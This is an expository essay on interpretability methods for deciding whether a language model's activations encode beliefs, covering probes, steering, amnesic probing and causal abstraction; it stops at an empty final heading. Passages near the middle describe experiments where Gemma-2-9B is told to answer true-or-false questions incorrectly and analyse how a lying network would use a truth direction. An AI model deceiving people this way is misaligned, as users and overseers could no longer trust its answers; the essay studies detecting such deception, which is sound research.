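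None of this shows that networks must store everything linearly. Only the final layer has to suit a linear readout, and networks can also extract simple nonlinear features quickly. Take the product of two signs, from which linear probes extract 0 bits. If a and b are each 1 or −1, then

ab = max(0, a + b) + max(0, −a − b) − 1.

A single ReLU, a common type of neuron, can compute each maximum. Two neurons in the next layer are therefore enough to produce the product, so a linear V can miss information that the network needs only one more layer to use.

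In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue that a ReLU network can treat two groups of inputs as distinct features only if they are linearly separated. A ReLU neuron switches on at one side of a flat boundary, so a neuron that responds to only one group separates the two linearly. This argument assumes that such a neuron exists, but a network might instead distinguish the groups by which combinations of neurons are active. Walker and colleagues also argue that linear separation is not sufficient, because later layers may erase the difference. They propose looking for features in centroids, which they compute from how a component's output changes with its input. This ties the features to what the network does, but they still look for linear directions among the centroids.

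Direct evidence of nonlinear features in language models is modest. *DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) grouped activations into clusters that each contain a single label and don't overlap clusters with other labels. Four of five language models needed 17 clusters for 17 parts of speech, so linear boundaries can separate the labels. The fifth, RoBERTa-large, needed 1,487, yet a linear classifier fitted 99.97% of its training labels, so few words can have caused the extra clusters. Other features form curves. Work cited in *Pareto Probing* found that BERT often stores a word's position in the sentence along a spiral, which a linear readout can't follow from one end to the other.

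### Othello and the choice of labels

A decoder is easier to evaluate on a network whose correct internal state is known, such as Othello-GPT, where the moves in the input determine what is on each square. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) found that linear probes for black, white and empty squares had error rates of at least 20%, hardly better than the roughly 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the random network. They concluded that if the network represents the board, it does not do so in a simple linear form.

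Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", meaning the pieces of the player about to move and those of the opponent. The accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same figures and finds that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT.

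The two-sign example explains the difference. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The piece is black exactly when mt = 1. If the network stores m and t in separate directions, a linear probe can read either but not their product. The 75% accuracy fits this account. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time.

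The new labels also suit the game better, because with pieces labeled "mine" and "yours", the same rule determines the legal moves for both players. Nanda and colleagues changed the network's moves by adding these directions to its activations, which supports their interpretation.

For a decoding definition, the choice of labels matters as much as the choice of V. With a linear V, the network believes that a square is "mine" but not that it is black, even though anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out one from the other. A probe for truth can run into the same problem. In the early layers of a LLaMA-2 model, the strongest direction represented whether a city and a country were associated. A sentence was true if the two were associated and it didn't contain "not", or if they weren't associated and it did. Someone who tried only the label "true" might conclude that the network stored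 the information nonlinearly, or not at all.

We can't allow every relabelling, though. For any direction in the activations, we could invent a property that a sentence has when its activation lies far enough along that direction. A linear probe would decode this property perfectly, even if the property meant nothing. "Mine" and "yours" are good labels because they describe the game independently of the network.

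### Hidden Markov processes

Beliefs often come in degrees, unlike the states of Othello squares. Hidden Markov processes provide a test with known probabilities. Such a process moves between hidden states at random and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who knows how the process works but sees only the symbols can use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each hidden state. This distribution is called the belief state.

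*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who doesn't know where the process is in this cycle starts by giving each of the three positions probability ⅓. If the observer then sees a 0, it can't have come from the step that always emits 1, and it is twice as likely to have come from the step that always emits 0 as from the random step. The observer therefore gives probability ⅔ to the next digit being the fixed 1 and ⅓ to its being the fixed 0. If the next digit is another 0, it must be the fixed one, so the digit after it will be a 1.

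In general, let η be the row of current probabilities, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ contain the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each hidden state to each other one. After seeing x, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones and the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next symbol of such processes, then fitted a linear map (plus a constant) from the activations to the belief states. For Mess3, a process with three hidden states, the correct belief states form a fractal, and the linear readout of the final layer reproduced it closely. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the readout collapsed to a single point, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

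A second process combined two random bits with a third bit that depended on both. No single layer represented its 36 belief states well, but a linear readout of all the layers together did. A decoding definition that used one layer would have missed them, even with the right V. The network was tracking more than the next symbol, because distances between the decoded states closely matched the distances between the correct belief states (R², the share of variation that a fit accounts for, was 0.95) and matched differences in next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

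Other researchers have extended the method to ordinary language models. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six models long sequences of letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, most of which are unlikely to have appeared in their training data. At the best layer for each model and process, linear readouts of the belief state had R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), where a variable with eight states influenced natural-looking text, the R² at the best layer was only 0.49. The readout at that layer gave the correct current state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer. The shortfall could come from the network or from a readout that is too simple.

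These experiments support linear decoders, but a good linear fit can still mislead. For Mess3, the belief state is a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities, so a linear probe can't show which of the two a network represents. Balcells and colleagues avoided this problem by using processes in which those probabilities don't linearly determine the belief state. But they also found that activations from much simpler sequences, in which each symbol depended on at most the one before it, often fit the full process's belief states surprisingly well. They caution that linear regression can find apparent structure that a network doesn't encode, especially when the target has few dimensions.

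We might expect a linear form because every prediction is a weighted sum of the belief probabilities. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) notes that the probability of any future sequence X is ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**, where T⁽ˣ⁾ is now the product of the matrices for its symbols. But a network doesn't have to store the probabilities linearly to predict well. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the three-bit process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. With a linear V, only the trained transformer would have beliefs about the hidden state, although the hand-built one predicts at least as well.

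Even when we know the process, the correct state depends on how we describe it. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, and their hidden states differ. Shai and colleagues therefore use a minimal description based on what each past sequence implies about the future. There is no comparable standard for choosing the correct description for most of what people say.

### Language models as decoders

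A decoder can itself be a language model. Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles in December 2025, which are language models trained to take a network's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. An oracle doesn't need a new set of labelled statements for every question, so we could in principle use one to test whether a network believes a given proposition, as long as we can put the proposition into words.

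An oracle's own knowledge can distort its output about a network. If a network merely copies "Paris is in France" into its activations, an oracle might recover the sentence, use its own knowledge to classify it as true and report that the network believes it. The imagined Othello probe that had learned the rules of the game made the same mistake about a single game, but an oracle could make it about nearly any subject.

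Control tasks may not detect this. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used prompts to turn a language model into a probe for parts of speech. The probe was 74.48% accurate on randomly assigned tags, less than 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a random task measures only what the probe contributes. When the decoder is a language model, it is hard to separate what the model learned during pretraining, what it learned as a probe and what it got from the activation.

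We could give the oracle the sentence alone, then the sentence with the activation, and measure how much the activation improves its answers. But if the oracle has already learned that Paris is in France, the activation can't improve its answer, even if the network has learned it too. The comparison is informative only when the oracle can't answer from the sentence alone. Researchers could, for instance, train the network on an invented fact that is absent from the oracle's training data.

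Another test uses two copies of a network, one retrained to treat Paris as a city in Italy. Both process the same sentence, and the oracle receives one activation at a time. An oracle that relies on its own knowledge of geography will give the same answer for both. If its answers follow the difference between the copies, it must be using something in the activations. It might still rely on its own knowledge when an activation is harder to decode, so success on retrained facts would not guarantee that its other answers come from the network's activations.

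A decoding definition must also specify whether V contains every oracle that someone could train or just one. If it contains all of them, some will contain a lot of information themselves, and the network would count as believing much of it. Using a single oracle gives definite answers, but replacing it with a newer version could change what the network counts as believing even if the network stayed the same.

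## Use, or whether the network acts on what the probe reads

The rules for choosing a decoder family concern what a decoder can extract from an activation. Even under a perfect rule, the network might not use that information. If no later layer depends on whether an activation marks a statement as true, calling the mark a belief explains nothing about the network's behaviour.

### Decodable but unused

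Neuroscientists face the same problem. For example, they record brain activity while a person looks at stripes tilted left or right, then train a linear classifier to tell from that activity which way the stripes tilted. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that if information can be decoded from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence about what the pattern represents. The reasoning is that a linear classifier does roughly what other neurons could do, so the brain could use whatever the classifier finds. Pimentel and colleagues had a similar reason for giving a probe the same architecture as the part of the network that receives the activations.

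Ritchie and colleagues argue that the dictum is false because researchers rarely know what information a classifier relies on. Classifiers decode the direction of motion better from V1, an early visual area, than from MT+, even though most cells in MT+ encode the direction of motion and fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion at all. The classifiers seem to rely on a bias in how V1 responds to different directions, which has little to do with how the brain encodes motion.

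Some of the difficulty in telling what information a brain uses comes from scanners, which blur together the activity of many neurons. Researchers can record a network's activations exactly, but even exact records don't show what information the network uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks that had no use for a property and found that probes could still decode it.

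The researchers trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For some networks, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 of the 392,702 training pairs. Since tense never varied, it could not help with the task. They trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs, then trained probes to tell past from present tense. In one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate after training on only past-tense pairs and 82.9% accurate after training on ordinary pairs. Guessing would have given 50%. The same comparison gave 78.8% and 79.5% for whether the subject was singular, and 75.5% and 76.1% for whether the object was.

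Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started a network with random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. These were small networks of an older kind, but large language models also inherit a great deal from pretraining. After further training, a model might keep a truth direction that once helped it predict text but no longer affects its answers.

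### Removing a feature

One way to test for use is to delete a property from the activations and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, start by training a linear probe for the property. If its weights are w, they remove the part of each activation that lies along w:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w.

That probe now gives every activation the same score. Other directions may still carry information about the property, so they train a new probe on what is left and remove its direction too, repeating this until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then run the rest of the network on the altered activations.

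Removing directions repeatedly can erase information other than truth, as the four statements used earlier to compare probes show. Their activations were (3, 1) and (1, −1) for the true statements and (−1, 1) and (−3, −1) for the false ones, and the second statement in each pair was short. Logistic regression found w = (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves (2, 2) and (0, 0) for the true statements, and (0, 0) and (−2, −2) for the false ones. A new probe along (1, 1) can still classify three of the four correctly, so a second round removes that direction too. Every activation is now (0, 0) and no longer encodes either the statement's truth or its length, so the loss of either could explain a change in the output.

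Elazar and colleagues therefore use two controls. In the first, they remove the same number of random directions to measure how much damage any removal of that size does. In the second, they give the network the correct value of the property as an extra input and retrain the layer that follows. If accuracy recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the damage.

They tested the final layer of BERT on predicting the word at each position. BERT could see the word, so it was right 94% of the time before any information was removed.

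| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. A probe could also easily tell whether a word began a phrase, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy barely correlated with how much damage removing the property did.

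When removal has no effect, the network may still use the property. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Their method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers might use a nonlinear version. In one model, Ying and colleagues found five perpendicular directions that each separated true from false statements. An experimenter who removed only one might conclude that the network did not use truth when it was relying on the others.

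### Pushing activations along a direction

Steering changes a feature instead of deleting it. The experimenter adds a multiple of a direction to an activation and lets the rest of the network run. Marks and Tegmark used steering to make LLaMA-2 models label false statements as true and true ones as false.

They first had to find where to intervene. They gave the model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", followed by "This statement is:", and recorded how much more probable it made "TRUE" than "FALSE" as the next word. Then they replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Three groups of activations affected this result: those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement, including its full stop, and those at the end of the prompt, where the model was already computing its answer. They chose the second group because an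 activation there can reflect the whole statement before the model starts to answer.

Next, they scaled each probe's direction so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one, according to that probe. They added it to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, with two labelled examples earlier in the prompt. Let D be the average probability of "TRUE" minus the average probability of "FALSE". The normalised indirect effect is

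(D for altered false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

If D is −0.8 for false statements, 0.8 for true ones and 0.4 for the altered ones, the effect is 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means that the intervention did nothing, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as real truths. They also subtracted the direction from true statements and measured the effect in the same way. The 13-billion-parameter model gave these results:

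| Training data | Probe | False to true | True to false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The model's answers clearly depend on something along these directions. But logistic regression and the difference of means classified the Spanish statements about equally well, and only the difference-of-means direction had a large effect. This is awkward for a decoding definition that picks the decoder with the lowest cross-entropy, because logistic regression minimises cross-entropy. The gap between the two effects was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model.

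The last row of the table is harder to explain, because that probe detected truth poorly on some datasets but its direction still changed the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happens because truth and likelihood nearly coincide for the Spanish statements, though they list the result among their open questions. A direction can therefore pass a steering test for truth without representing truth.

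Schouten and colleagues tested whether changing how a model represents the truth of one statement would change how it represents the truth of another. Their prompts gave premises such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" and "December is during the winter for New York", followed by an answer to the question of when New York has its shortest period of daylight. They shifted the activations of the premises towards "false" in seven layers of a LLaMA-2 model, then used the same direction to read how probable the model represented the answer as being. The probability fell for answers that followed from the premises and rose for answers that contradicted them. The largest change was about ten percentage points, so premises seem to affect conclusions by other routes too. The result is still relevant to whether the model has beliefs, since people use their beliefs to form other beliefs.

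### When decoding and control come apart

Recent experiments have found that probes can decode information that doesn't control a network's behaviour, and can fail to decode information that does. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small networks trained on sequences of balanced brackets. Probes can decode how deeply the brackets are nested, but removing that information has almost no effect on the networks' behaviour. The networks depend much more on attention, with each closing bracket attending almost entirely to the matching opening bracket. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a Gemma model asked to make risky choices. A linear probe could decode from the activations whether an earlier gain or loss was realised or only on paper, but steering along the probe's direction did not reliably change the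 choices.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch between decoding and use in a vision transformer that counts the objects in an image. They copied activations from the network's run on an image with two objects into its run on an image with one. Copying the activation of the object that both images shared changed the network's answer from one to two, but only in the middle layers, where probes could barely decode the count from such activations. In the final layers, probes decoded the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations did not change the answer, probably because the network had already moved the count to the token from which it produces its answer.

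In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) compared steering with decoding on 12 tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, in six language models. The steering vector was the average difference between activations with and without worked examples of the task. To decode the answer, Nadaf applied each model's final readout to its earlier layers. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the readout did not recover the answer at any layer. The reverse happened in only three. A nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the 10.

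These vectors probably trigger an operation, such as finding an antonym, and later layers then compute the answer. Steering worked best in layers 2 to 8, while the answer became readable only in layers 28 to 32. Similarly, steering along a direction might change how a network evaluates whether a statement is true, even if the direction doesn't encode the result of that evaluation.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of a truth probe's role in deception. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. The general truth direction proposed by Bürger and colleagues still separated true statements from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing this direction changed the model's answer for 18% of the statements, so the model made some use of it.

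They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of many features, to find which parts of the direction mattered. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both measures changed 12% of the answers. Removing the 16 best aligned with the probe changed 6%, although it shifted the probe's own score more than three times as far. Removing features chosen for both their alignment and how strongly they were active changed 18%. A probe's weights alone are a poor guide to what the network uses, but they are more useful when combined with the activations.

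In a sample of 800 statements, removing the 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". If the model had been using its beliefs to choose false answers, we would expect the opposite, because it would have lost its reason for calling true statements false. But it had answered "True" to 710 of the statements before the intervention, so there were few "False" answers to change. Its accuracy was also 40%, when perfect obedience would have brought it to zero. The experiment therefore shows that the direction affects answers, but provides little evidence about how a model that lies reliably would use it.

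### Two versions of the use condition

Harding requires a network to use a pattern of activations in the right way for its task. This is easy to check for grammatical number, because number has a fixed effect on the verb. After "People", a language model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". If we edit the activation from plural to singular, "is" should become more likely.

Herrmann and Levinstein require what the probe reads to play a role appropriate for belief. This is harder to check because a belief's effect on the output depends on the system's goals, and because we have no good account of the overall algorithm a language model follows.

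A simple example shows how this affects an experiment. Let b be 1 if a network believes a statement and −1 if it disbelieves it, and let g be 1 if the network aims to inform and −1 if it aims to deceive. The network answers "true" when gb = 1 and "false" when gb = −1. Suppose half the prompts in a test call for honesty and half for deception. Changing b from −1 to 1 changes the answers from "false" to "true" in the honest half and from "true" to "false" in the deceptive half. An experimenter who averages over all the prompts will measure no effect, even though every answer depends on the belief.

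Changing g also has the same effect on a single answer as changing b. If steering turns "true" into "false", the experimenter may have changed what the network believes or made it lie. The experimenter could distinguish the two by asking about other statements, since a change of goal should affect those answers as well.

*Representation in large language models* proposes another criterion for the right kind of use, that a system's behaviour must depend on a representation in a way that fits its content. Someone who soaks up spilled milk with a map of Toronto is using the map, but not its information about the streets. Someone who always reads a compass backwards does use the compass's information, but reliably gets lost. So a representation can meet this criterion without making the system successful. Herrmann and Levinstein expect true beliefs to improve a network's performance in general,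 which is easier to test but could miss a network that systematically misuses its beliefs.

### Whether one quiz answer is enough

Marks and Tegmark measured only whether a model labelled a statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". A state that only prepared the model to output one of those words would pass their test, which seems too little for belief. If a student marked "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true but saw no reason to take one out in the rain, we would doubt that they believed it.

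Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate a broader test with a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for someone who is going out in the rain and wants to stay dry. The model picks the umbrella. If we push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the representation as a belief. In their other example, the model has to recommend the cheaper of two record players, and the experimenter interferes with its representation of "75 is bigger than 50". They do not report running either test.

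Schouten and colleagues showed more than an effect on a quiz answer, because changing one verdict affected another. But they measured the second verdict with the same direction, so a network could pass their test even if its verdicts affected only one another and never what it writes.

A use condition for belief could specify several tasks in advance and predict how the network's answer to each should change if it came to disbelieve the statement. The tasks might include a direct question, an inference, a practical choice and a request to lie, along with unrelated questions whose answers should stay the same. How many of these a network has to pass is a matter of degree, as Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions allow. The person writing the definition still chooses the tasks, but the results also depend on what the network does after the point where the probe reads. Two networks with the same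 layers up to that point would give the probe identical activations, even though only one of them might use those activations later.

The condition can't require a belief to affect every output. A model translating a document about snails may judge a sentence true without this affecting the translation. The condition should instead concern what the model would do if the sentence's truth became relevant. This is easier to test in language models than in people, because the activation at the end of a statement is the same whatever text follows it. An experimenter can put the statement first, alter its activation in the same way each time, and then add a request for an honest answer, a lie or a practical recommendation. If the activation marks whether the statement is true, pushing it towards "true" should make the answer "true" more likely after the request for honesty and less likely after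 the request for a lie. If it only prepares the model to say "true", the same change would make that answer more likely after both requests.

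## Causal abstraction and the problem of unrestricted alignment

A steering experiment tests one prediction, such as that pushing an activation towards "true" will change the network's answer. Causal abstraction tests many such predictions together. The predictions come from a simple algorithm, and if the network responds to interventions as the algorithm does, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. A definition of belief based on this idea would seem to include the use condition already, because a state that didn't affect the output couldn't match the algorithm.

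### An algorithm with one inner variable

Suppose an algorithm reads a statement p and has one inner variable, B, which stands for "p is true". It sets B to 1 if p is true and 0 if p is false, then answers "true" if B is 1 and "false" if B is 0. We can intervene by overwriting B and then letting the algorithm answer as usual.

In an interchange intervention, the new value of B comes from a second input. Suppose the base input is "Paris is in Italy" and the source input is "Rome is in Italy". For the base input, B is normally 0 and the algorithm answers "false". If we replace B with its value from the source input, which is 1, the algorithm answers "true".

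To do the same to a network, we run it on both statements and save both activations at the chosen site. We then replace part of the base activation with the same part of the source activation and run the later layers. If the replaced part plays the role of B, the network will answer "true" to the statement about Paris. When both statements are true, or both false, the swap should not change the answer. Replacing the whole activation would prove little, because it would carry over everything the network had encoded about the source.

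*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a hand-built network in which the neurons corresponding to an inner variable are easy to find. The network receives two pairs of numbers and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the numbers are equal in both pairs or in neither. For the first pair, x₁ and x₂, one neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). Their outputs are equal only when x₁ = x₂, so together the two neurons play the role of the variable "the first pair match".

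The general condition is

τ(the network's run under i) = the algorithm's run under ω(i).

Here i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. The equation has to hold for every intervention that has a match.

### Alignment maps

A trained network seldom dedicates separate neurons to each variable. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work found no suitable groups of neurons in a network trained on the matching task, but did find the variables after rotating the activation space. A rotation is one kind of alignment map, a function φ that expresses activations in new coordinates. The function must be invertible so that we can swap some of the new coordinates, convert back to an ordinary activation, and resume the run.

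The four statements used earlier to compare probes show how this works. A statement's truth shifted its activation by (2, 0) or (−2, 0), and its length by (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Let

φ(h₁, h₂) = (h₁ − h₂, h₂).

The first new coordinate is 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, whatever their length. Suppose the base is a short false statement with activation (−3, −1) and the source is a long true one with activation (3, 1). In the new coordinates these are (−2, −1) and (2, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (2, −1). This converts back to (1, −1), the activation of a short true statement, so the swap changes whether the statement is true but not its length.

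For any linear φ and a swap of one coordinate, the result is

h′ = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) q,

where r is the first row of φ's matrix and q is the first column of its inverse. The map reads the difference between the two inputs along r and writes it along q. Here r = (1, −1), the direction that logistic regression found for these statements, and q = (1, 0), which points the same way as the difference of means. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, but other linear maps do not.

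### Distributed alignment search

Researchers usually find φ by training it with a procedure called distributed alignment search. They choose an algorithm, a site and the number of coordinates that will represent B, and keep the network's weights fixed. For each pair of inputs, they compute the algorithm's answer after the swap and perform the matching swap in the network through φ. They then adjust φ so that the network assigns a higher probability to that answer.

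Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of new pairs for which the network's answer after the swap agrees with the algorithm's. An IIA of 50% may mean nothing, because a correct network whose answers never change after a swap also scores 50% if the two statements differ in truth value in half the pairs.

These tools suggest the following definition:

**A network believes p on input s if and only if some alignment map in V makes the algorithm with the inner variable "p is true" an abstraction of the network, and on input s the coordinates that stand for this variable mark p as true.**

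V is now a family of alignment maps instead of decoders, and in practice a researcher would accept any map whose IIA is above a set level. This definition looks like an improvement on decoding alone, because a powerful decoder can compute whether a statement is true, but here the network's later layers have to produce the answer.

### The triviality theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the improvement disappears if V contains every invertible map. Their theorem has five assumptions:

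- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer, which is close to what Nikolaou and colleagues proved for language models.
- From any layer, the later layers can produce every possible answer. For each answer, some activation makes it strictly more probable than all the others.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to host the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
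- The network solves the task, so it gives the correct answer to every input.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of the network, because some alignment map makes the algorithm and the network agree under every interchange intervention, even when several are applied at once.

The proof is easiest to follow with one inner variable. Because the inputs are countable, they produce only countably many activations, whereas a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. The proof can therefore use a φ for which each new coordinate identifies the input by itself. After a swap, the first coordinate identifies the source input and the remaining coordinates identify the base input, which together determine the algorithm's output.

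No actual input produces such a hybrid, so the proof can let φ convert it back into any activation from which the later layers give the algorithm's answer. Such an activation exists by the third assumption, and there are uncountably many because changing it slightly doesn't alter the answer. There are only countably many hybrids, so each can have its own activation, and φ remains invertible.

With 1,000 statements, there are 999,000 hybrids. The map φ is in effect a table of the algorithm's answers for all of them, so the answers come from φ, even though the definition attributes them to the network. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

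The theorem is as damaging to the definition of belief as unrestricted decoders were. Consider an algorithm whose inner variable is "most people believe p", and whose last step reverses that answer wherever most people are wrong. It answers every question correctly, so it is an abstraction of any network that does. The same is true of an algorithm that starts from whether the sentence has an even number of letters and corrects the answer in the same way. Any network that answers every question correctly would therefore have inner variables for truth, popular opinion and parity, all equally well supported by the theorem.

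This theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, as the earlier result about unrestricted decoders does, because its fifth assumption excludes them. When nothing is swapped, the alignment map has no effect on the network's answer, so no choice of map can correct a wrong one.

### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

The experiments go beyond the theorem because many used networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of alignment map. The simplest selected individual neurons, the linear ones were essentially rotations, and the nonlinear ones were invertible neural networks.

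The first experiment used a small network with three layers of 16 neurons, trained on the matching task with each number replaced by a list of four numbers. With linear maps, an algorithm that first checks each pair had a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the first two, which seemed to show where the network kept the results of those checks. With nonlinear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the difference between layers disappeared. Nonlinear maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on a network of the same design with random weights.

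A more telling experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. Let X, Y and Z each be the statement that a certain pair of lists match. The task was to decide whether "(X and Y) or (Y and Z)" is true. This formula is logically equivalent to "Y and (X or Z)", but the two have different intermediate variables. The researchers trained one network to compute "X and Y" and "Y and Z" in its second layer, and another to follow "Y and (X or Z)". With linear maps, the algorithm each network was trained to follow had a perfect IIA, while the other algorithm had about 75% in the first network and about 65% in the second. With nonlinear maps, this difference almost vanished in the first network and vanished completely in the second.

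In the other main task, language models from the Pythia family had to complete texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm's inner variable recorded which of the two people was giving the object. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps achieved perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with fully trained small models that had failed to learn the task.

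The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map had near-perfect IIA from the start, so its score could not show when the model learned the task. The linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and became near-perfect only once training was complete.

A network that fails a task can still have a high IIA because IIA counts only the answers after a swap, and a trained map can place the swapped activation wherever the later layers happen to give the required answer. The failure would show if base and source were the same input, since the swap would then change nothing, but a test that uses only different inputs never reveals it. Even linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that the map may have learned part of the task.

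For one algorithm, which copied the first list into its inner variable, IIA stayed near 50% in the trained network with every map. The activations probably did contain the list, since the researchers found no two identical activations among 1,280,000 inputs. A nonlinear map trained on 1,000 examples reached over 99% on those examples, but with 1,280,000 it never passed 55% even on its training data. The map was probably too small for the function it had to learn. So although the theorem shows that a suitable map exists, the experimental results depend on what a particular map can learn.

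### Parasite features

Restricting V to linear maps avoids the theorem, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also find a variable that the network doesn't use.

They start with a thought experiment about a language model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. A direction in one of its layers controls which verb comes next. They then add a neuron to that layer. Its value is −1 when the subject is masculine and 1 when it is feminine, but it has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one.

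Write the relevant part of an activation as (g, n), where g is the inert neuron and n is the position along the direction that controls the verb. Suppose the model writes "are" if n is above 0.5 and "is" if n is below −0.5. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −1), since both subjects are singular. Choose a linear map that reads along (1, 0) and writes along (1, 1). With the man as base and the woman as source, the swap gives

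(−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1),

and the model continues with "are". A researcher could conclude that gender controls the verb in this model, though it plainly doesn't. The map has carried the signal from the inert neuron to the direction that matters. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature: a link, made by the alignment map, between a direction that sorts the inputs and an unrelated direction that steers the output.

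They also prove a general condition under which linear maps can do this. Let k be how far the map moves an activation along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the sorting direction. Suppose that

- along the sorting direction, the two groups of inputs are more than 2d apart, and inputs in the same group differ by at most e;
- along the steering direction, the output switches at −c and c, and every activation is within m of zero but at least a away from either switching point.

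A swap between groups changes the output if 2dk is at least m + c. A swap within a group leaves it alone if ek is less than a. Some k satisfies both whenever

a / e > (m + c) / (2d).

A parasite therefore requires only two directions that aren't parallel and groups that are tight enough along the first. For swaps within a group, the proof shows only that the output does not change. The network then agrees with the algorithm only if it already gave the algorithm's answer, so this theorem also relies on the network solving the task, which is not among its listed assumptions.

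Producing a parasite is harder with rotations because they can't amplify a difference. A rotation that reads and writes along the diagonal between the two directions would move the man's activation only to (0, 0), which is not far enough to produce "are". But if the inert neuron's values were −3 and 3, the same rotation would move (−3, −1) to (0, 2), and the verb would change. A strong enough irrelevant signal can therefore produce a parasite even with rotations, and the paper proves a version of the theorem for them under stricter conditions.

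### Parasites in real models

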